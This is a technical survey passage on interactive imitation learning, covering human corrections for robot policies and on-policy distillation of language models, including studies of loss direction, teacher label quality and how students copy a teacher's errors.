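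Taking over from a robot is particularly awkward when it is pressing on something, because the human would have to match its force instantly. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, leave the policy running and let a person push the robot by a handle. The arm yields by about a centimetre for every 10 newtons, so the person can feel what the policy is doing and make a small adjustment. A second, smaller policy learns these adjustments and adds them to the first policy's actions. Its training data also includes moments without a correction, labelled with an adjustment of zero, so that it learns when not to change those actions.

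The two tasks were to stand books upright on a shelf and to fit a belt around two pulleys. For each task, the first policy trained on 150 demonstrations, and a person then corrected it in 50 episodes. Xu and colleagues report that training a second policy on these corrections raised success rates by over 50 per cent, with 20 trials per policy. The improvement does not come from the corrections alone, because the second policy also had a force sensor and updated 50 times a second, while the first updated once a second. Retraining or fine-tuning the first policy on new data worked less well, but those versions could not use the force readings.

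In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an operator who takes over first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current stage of the task from there. In ordinary takeovers, operators mostly push ahead from wherever the robot is. In a simulated assembly task, ordinary takeovers contained three to ten times as many frames of pushing ahead as of moving back. With RaC, the ratio was between one and two.

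Moving back undoes some progress, but it teaches the robot to try again. If a robot completes a stage on half its attempts and can always return to the start, it succeeds within three attempts with probability 0.875. Returning is often easier to learn than the stage itself, because many starting positions will do. For example, the robot can start with a shirt lying on a table in many different ways, but it has to insert the hanger into the collar precisely.

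RaC also ends the rollout as soon as the operator finishes correcting. The data therefore includes later stages only when the learner reaches them without help, which avoids positions that an operator helped set up. In the simulated task, stopping early gave better results than letting the robot continue.

Hu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on three tasks:

| Task | Rounds of corrections |
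|---|---|
| Hanging a shirt | 6 |
| Sealing an airtight container | 10 |
| Packing a takeaway box | 9 |

With five hours of RaC data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. The paper compares this with an earlier system that reached 75 per cent after about 89 hours of demonstrations, but the robots and set-ups were not identical. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's own comparison on the shirt task, where RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as demonstrations alone and also did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections. The training data included the robot's unaided successes, which did not count towards the human data budget although someone had to watch those rollouts.

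Policies from later rounds made more recoveries in their successful rollouts and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that retrying improves success. But these policies had also trained on more data, so the correlation doesn't prove that the retries caused the improvement.

None of the real-robot policies in these three studies were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards for its own attempts, so reinforcement learning can't explain their results. Hu and colleagues suggest adding it to RaC. If the combined system did better, researchers would need to train a version on the same corrections without rewards to find out how much of the gain came from the corrections.

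## What happens when a language model is trained on a stronger model's labels for its own text?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is a complete response. The learner is usually called the student, and the expert is a stronger model, the teacher, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The dynamics are simple, because each action adds a token to the state. But the student can't erase anything, so a mistake in its third line is still part of its input when it writes the fortieth.

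Training the student on responses the teacher wrote is behaviour cloning, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early form, generalised knowledge distillation (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Large developers now use both approaches. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 used OPD with several specialist teachers, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash used SFT.

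### One training step

1. The student writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher reads the responses and computes its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The program compares these with the student's probabilities and computes a loss.
4. The student's weights move one gradient step.
5. The program discards the responses, and the updated student writes new ones.

Labeling takes little compute because the teacher only has to process existing text. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts per step and, for some models, responses of up to 4,096 tokens, so one step could produce more than half a million labels.

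The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's policy π_S and the teacher's π_T, summed over the positions in the student's responses:

loss = average over the student's responses of Σ KL(π_S(·|s_t) ‖ π_T(·|s_t)), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)).

The second sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose only two tokens are possible: "So", which continues the argument, and "But", which questions it. The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The reverse KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. It would be zero if the two models agreed. The forward KL swaps the models' roles, so the teacher's probabilities weight the logarithms. In this example, it is about 0.75.

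Many programs score only the token the student wrote, using log π_T − log π_S. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative scores. In the example, "So" scores −0.81 and "But" scores 1.79. The average, weighted by how often the student writes each, is −0.55, which is the negative of the reverse KL. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes other versions that compare a few candidate tokens or the whole vocabulary.

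Reverse KL strongly penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that it gives the student little direct signal to learn outputs it never produces. If the teacher sometimes passes a bollard on the left and sometimes on the right, a student that always goes left receives only a small penalty.

The loss also treats each state as given. It compares the next token but leaves out how that token changes the states that follow.

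### What separates it from DAgger

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) treats the source of the history and the source of the current action as separate choices. DAgger combines the learner's history with the expert's action:

| History written by | Teacher's action | Student's action, scored by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Behaviour cloning | A hybrid of the two approaches |
| Student | DAgger | On-policy distillation |

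*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that minimising the forward KL on the student's text from all rounds so far is DAgger's supervised training problem, with the teacher's probabilities in place of single actions. Most on-policy distillation uses the reverse KL and discards old text, so DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adds that on-policy distillation is vulnerable at the start, when a weak student's responses contain few useful actions for the teacher to reward.

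On-policy distillation leaves few coverage gaps because the teacher scores every token of each new response the student generates. The exceptions are rare states and text beyond the length limit. So when on-policy distillation fails, the cause is more likely to be the labels or the loss than missing coverage.

### Missing coverage with perfect labels

*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a coverage gap alone can cause failure. A diffusion language model starts from a noisy or blank text and fills in many positions at once. In the proof, every valid text is all a's or all b's, with equal probability, so at the start each position taken alone is equally likely to be a or b. A student that learns these probabilities and matches the teacher on every partly completed valid text has zero loss on the teacher's states.

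When this student generates text, however, it draws each position independently, so ten positions all agree with probability 1 in 512. Otherwise the text mixes the two symbols, and the training data contain no labels for mixed texts. An ordinary language model with zero loss on the teacher's states would not fail like this, because it writes one token at a time and would never leave those states.

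### When the teacher's own text is enough

Ordinary language models make errors, so the student's text can differ from the teacher's. Xie and colleagues tested whether this gap is large enough to make on-policy training worthwhile. They used reinforcement learning to train specialist teachers from a base model, then trained a student from the same base model to combine the teachers' skills. Of the four methods they compared, two train on the teacher's text, a third lets the student respond to histories from the teacher's text, and the fourth is full on-policy distillation. The tests covered eleven benchmarks and four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned each method separately.

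All four methods reached nearly the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation used 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours for training as SFT. Xie and colleagues also revisited four published comparisons that favoured on-policy distillation. Its advantage shrank in all four once SFT used only successful teacher responses and its own learning rate. Changing the learning rate alone could shift SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 percentage points.

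This fits the theory of behavior cloning with log loss, in which querying the expert has no general advantage if the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same policy at every step. Here, the student and each teacher had the same architecture and starting weights, so the student could probably represent what the teachers had learned, and the student and teachers probably wrote similar text.

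The source of the text may still matter. The two methods that trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the teacher's text lowered its scores by 1.6 to 3.3 points on benchmarks outside the teachers' specialities, while the other two changed them by −0.8 to +0.6 points. Cloning may also do worse when the labels are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) derives better guarantees for on-policy distillation in that case.

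### Stored or fresh responses

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a student that trains on its own text needs to keep writing new text. In their method, Semi-OPD, the initial student writes all the responses once and the teacher scores them once. The student then trains on this fixed set with the same loss as in on-policy distillation. The method recomputes the student's probabilities at every step, so the training signal still changes.

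The experiments compared the methods on competition mathematics for 17 student–teacher pairs. Semi-OPD had higher average accuracy over training for 14 pairs, though by less than one percentage point for four of them. The table gives five examples. Overlap is the share of the 64 most probable next tokens that student and teacher have in common, measured on the initial student's text.

| Student and teacher | Overlap | Semi-OPD's average gain, points | Gain at the last step, points |
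|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 63.4% | 5.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2, its mathematics expert | 89.3% | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The gain correlated with the overlap at −0.73, and Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring overlap before choosing a method. However, the model family may explain some of this correlation. All eleven pairs with Qwen3 students favoured Semi-OPD and had an overlap of 70 per cent or less, while five of the other six pairs had an overlap above 70 per cent. Semi-OPD also saves computing time, though its largest speed-up, 11.4 times, was measured with responses of up to 4,096 tokens against responses of up to 16,384. For the Qwen3-14B pair, where both methods used the longer limit, it was 7.6 times faster.

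Fresh responses match the current student's states better than stored ones, so missing coverage can't explain why the fresh responses did worse. Zhao and colleagues found that during on-policy training the responses grew longer and contained more words such as "wait" and "but". By the end of training, they were 7 to 113 per cent longer than the stored responses in 15 of the 16 pairs measured. In one example, the initial student took 5,688 tokens to answer a problem about the hundreds digit of a sum. After 201 steps of on-policy training, the student used all 16,384 tokens allowed on the same problem without giving a final answer.

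A weak student can get into such a loop even if each label is reasonable. Suppose that after an error the teacher rechecks the text with probability 0.9, and that a recheck fixes the error 80 per cent of the time. If the error remains, the teacher faces the same choice again, so it makes about 1.1 rechecks on average. A student that copies the decision to recheck but fixes the error only 10 per cent of the time makes about 4.7. The label is right only for a model that can follow it up, which this student usually can't. AggreVaTe has the same weakness in the two-road example.

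Another experiment suggests that the repeated rounds themselves cause the worse result. When Zhao and colleagues switched a student from Semi-OPD to on-policy distillation, its accuracy on low-overlap pairs moved to the level that on-policy distillation reached from scratch, even if its accuracy had been higher before the switch. This is consistent with the theory of repeated retraining, in which convergence does not guarantee a good policy.

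Other tests in the study do suggest that coverage matters. Stored student responses worked better than stored teacher responses on both pairs tested. However, the experiment kept all other settings the same, which may have put the teacher responses at a disadvantage, since Xie and colleagues found that the best learning rates for the teacher's text were about five times higher than for on-policy training. Shortening the stored responses gave stronger evidence. Given the same total number of training tokens, students that saw only the first quarter of each response, and so lacked labels for the later stages of reasoning, learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than students that saw whole responses. Semi-OPD also did worse than on-policy distillation when it started from a base model without instruction training. Its stored text may have covered too few of the states that a better student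 reaches, or it may have been poor training material.

### A teacher on unfamiliar ground

A teacher can be worse at continuing the student's text than at solving a problem alone. *O$^2$PD* (2026) measured this on the MATH500 benchmark, where the student alone solved 73.8 per cent of problems and the teacher 85.8 per cent. The teacher became less accurate as it was given more of the student's text to continue, while the student improved with longer openings from the teacher. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher's accuracy fell markedly with length when the student's response was wrong, but not when it was right. The method therefore trains on the whole response if the student succeeds and only on an opening section if it fails.

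These tests, often cited as evidence of unreliable labels, measure something closer to the recovery cost. A teacher can correctly give a false step a low probability and still be unable to solve the problem from there. A teacher that fails a problem may also label parts of the student's response well. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept responses to problems the teacher failed but gave them different weights. The method first trained a copy of the student on problems the teacher had solved. It then gave a response to one of the other problems more weight if this training had made the response more probable and had done so evenly across the text. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 69.1 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 66.4 per cent for an existing method that trains on stored responses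 without this weighting.

*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) used the same teacher for all labels and varied only which model wrote the histories. Students did best when trained on the teacher's own histories and worse on those of larger or stronger models. The paper concludes that a teacher's labels are reliable only for histories the teacher would be likely to produce. But a stronger model's histories may also be further from the student's, so poor coverage could explain some of the drop in performance.

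### A capable teacher with misleading scores

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, separate the teacher's ability from its labels. Their students do household chores in ALFWorld, shop in WebShop and run experiments in ScienceWorld, all over many turns. For each of the untrained student's attempts, Zhao and Yu found the turn where the student differed most from the teacher, then ran the teacher from that turn eight times.

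In the main analysis, the teacher took over only from the fifth turn onwards, and it succeeded more often than the student had. With one successful takeover in its context, the teacher's probabilities for words of hesitation or searching in the student's original text, such as "maybe" and "look", fell by 6 to 17 per cent, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the student's other words. Without that context, the teacher's scores had not penalised the delays. Looking round the room once more is reasonable by itself, but a student that keeps looking runs out of turns. AggreVaTe would have penalised each wasted turn, which a next-token score does not do.

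Zhao and Yu then trained a copy of the teacher to give the informed scores without seeing the takeover. The table gives success rates for a teacher with 9 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion.

| Success, % | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student, from the selected states | 39.9 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| Teacher, from the same states | 44.2 | 10.2 | 27.5 |
| Student trained with the original teacher, whole task | 65.8 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
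| Student trained with the repaired teacher, whole task | 81.9 | 55.9 | 47.8 |

The repaired teacher also roughly halved the share of attempts that ran out of turns. This comparison is the best evidence that poor labels limit on-policy distillation, because both students trained on their own text with the same method and only the teacher's scores differed. The repair also worked when the student's own base model served as the teacher, so it did not require a larger model's knowledge.

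The claim that the teacher can finish the tasks is weaker, because it failed more than half the time from the selected states in every environment. The repair also taught the teacher something about the tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the successful takeovers, without the informed scores, was enough to raise the ALFWorld student to 76.8 per cent. The full method gained about five more points and required 19,200 takeovers and an environment that could return to a chosen state.

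Zhao and Yu describe the repair as free of task rewards, but in ALFWorld the main method kept takeovers that ended before the turn limit, which happened only when the attempt succeeded. Using a language model to judge the takeovers without seeing the outcome gave almost the same result, 82.6 per cent, so the improvement did not depend on knowing which attempts had succeeded.

### Shorter responses, takeovers and trained teachers

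If the teacher's labels are poor on later parts of the student's text, one remedy is to stop the response early. FastOPD does this by limiting training responses to a fixed length. *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Relay-OPD, in which the teacher briefly takes over writing the response. This happens at a position where the teacher's most probable next token is a word such as "But" or "Wait" and no such word is among the student's five most probable tokens. The teacher writes that word and three more paragraphs, and then the student continues. The response ends after the second takeover.

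Before training any student this way, Xu and colleagues tested letting the teacher take over from the student on 128 problems. Replacing one word at each takeover point raised the student's accuracy from 27.7 to 35.0 per cent, although the teacher wrote only 0.35 per cent of the tokens. Early intervention helped most, which fits the theory of compounding errors. Longer takeovers gave an accuracy of 42.0 per cent when they began at the first suitable positions, but 34.0 and then 29.5 per cent when they skipped more of those positions.

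For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, Relay-OPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 5.73 percentage points across eight benchmarks but beat FastOPD by only 1.49, so limiting response length, as FastOPD does, accounts for most of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that FastOPD beat Relay-OPD with a larger student and teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation scored 44.9 per cent, Relay-OPD 48.6, FastOPD 52.5 and Semi-OPD 57.4. Cutting responses short may help when fresh text has become long and repetitive, even though cutting stored text removes useful labels.

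Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, train the teacher instead. They cut off the initial student's responses at various points, let the teacher continue, and reward the teacher if the final answer is correct. The teacher can't rewrite the student's text, so it learns to recover from the student's errors. The trained teacher then scores the student and takes over as in Relay-OPD.

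The student reached 47.65 per cent, compared with 39.37 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.35 for Relay-OPD with a teacher that had practised solving problems from the beginning. Practising on student text therefore added about 2.3 points, and the gain was similar over three training runs. Ma and colleagues also found that this practice raised the teacher's accuracy at continuing student text by 2.55 points. It made the student's mistakes easier to recover from, but the experiment does not separate the effect of better scores from that of better takeovers. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes similar practice for the teacher without takeovers in the student's training, which could separate the two.

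### Which teacher errors the student copies

The direction of the KL divergence can determine which labels the student learns, even when the teacher and the student's text stay the same. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to make a known mistake. When scoring a list of eight items, the teachers stopped after the seventh in about a fifth of their responses. The students almost never did this at the start. After 42 training steps with the forward KL, their rate of this mistake had risen by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the models. With the reverse KL, it rose by less than 0.05 percentage points.

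The difference comes from how strongly each loss pushes a rare action. If the student makes a mistake with probability p and the teacher with probability q, the push on the student's log-odds is proportional to

- q − p for the forward KL,
- p(1 − p) · [logit(q) − logit(p)] for the reverse KL,

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). With p = 0.0007 and q = 0.2, the forward push is nearly 50 times as strong. Scoring every token in the vocabulary still transmitted almost nothing within 42 steps, so the problem was not just that the student rarely sampled the mistake. When Li and colleagues gave the reverse KL's gradient the same size as the forward KL's at that one decision, the students copied the mistake in both pairs tested. The formulas predict the direction of the effect but not its speed, because a network's decisions share weights.

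Training with reverse KL delays such errors but does not prevent them. When training ran for five times the original 42 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students made the mistake as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake, even in as few as 0.11 per cent of their responses, copied it within 42 steps.

The same factor would slow the learning of good actions that the student rarely takes, so a student can have a correct label in every state it visits and still learn very little from some of those labels. This may be why Relay-OPD's takeovers help, since they add a word to the training text that the student probably would not have written.

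A standard test can also miss copied errors. When the Qwen3 students always chose the most probable token, the mistake did not appear, because continuing the list was still more probable than stopping. It appeared only when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities.
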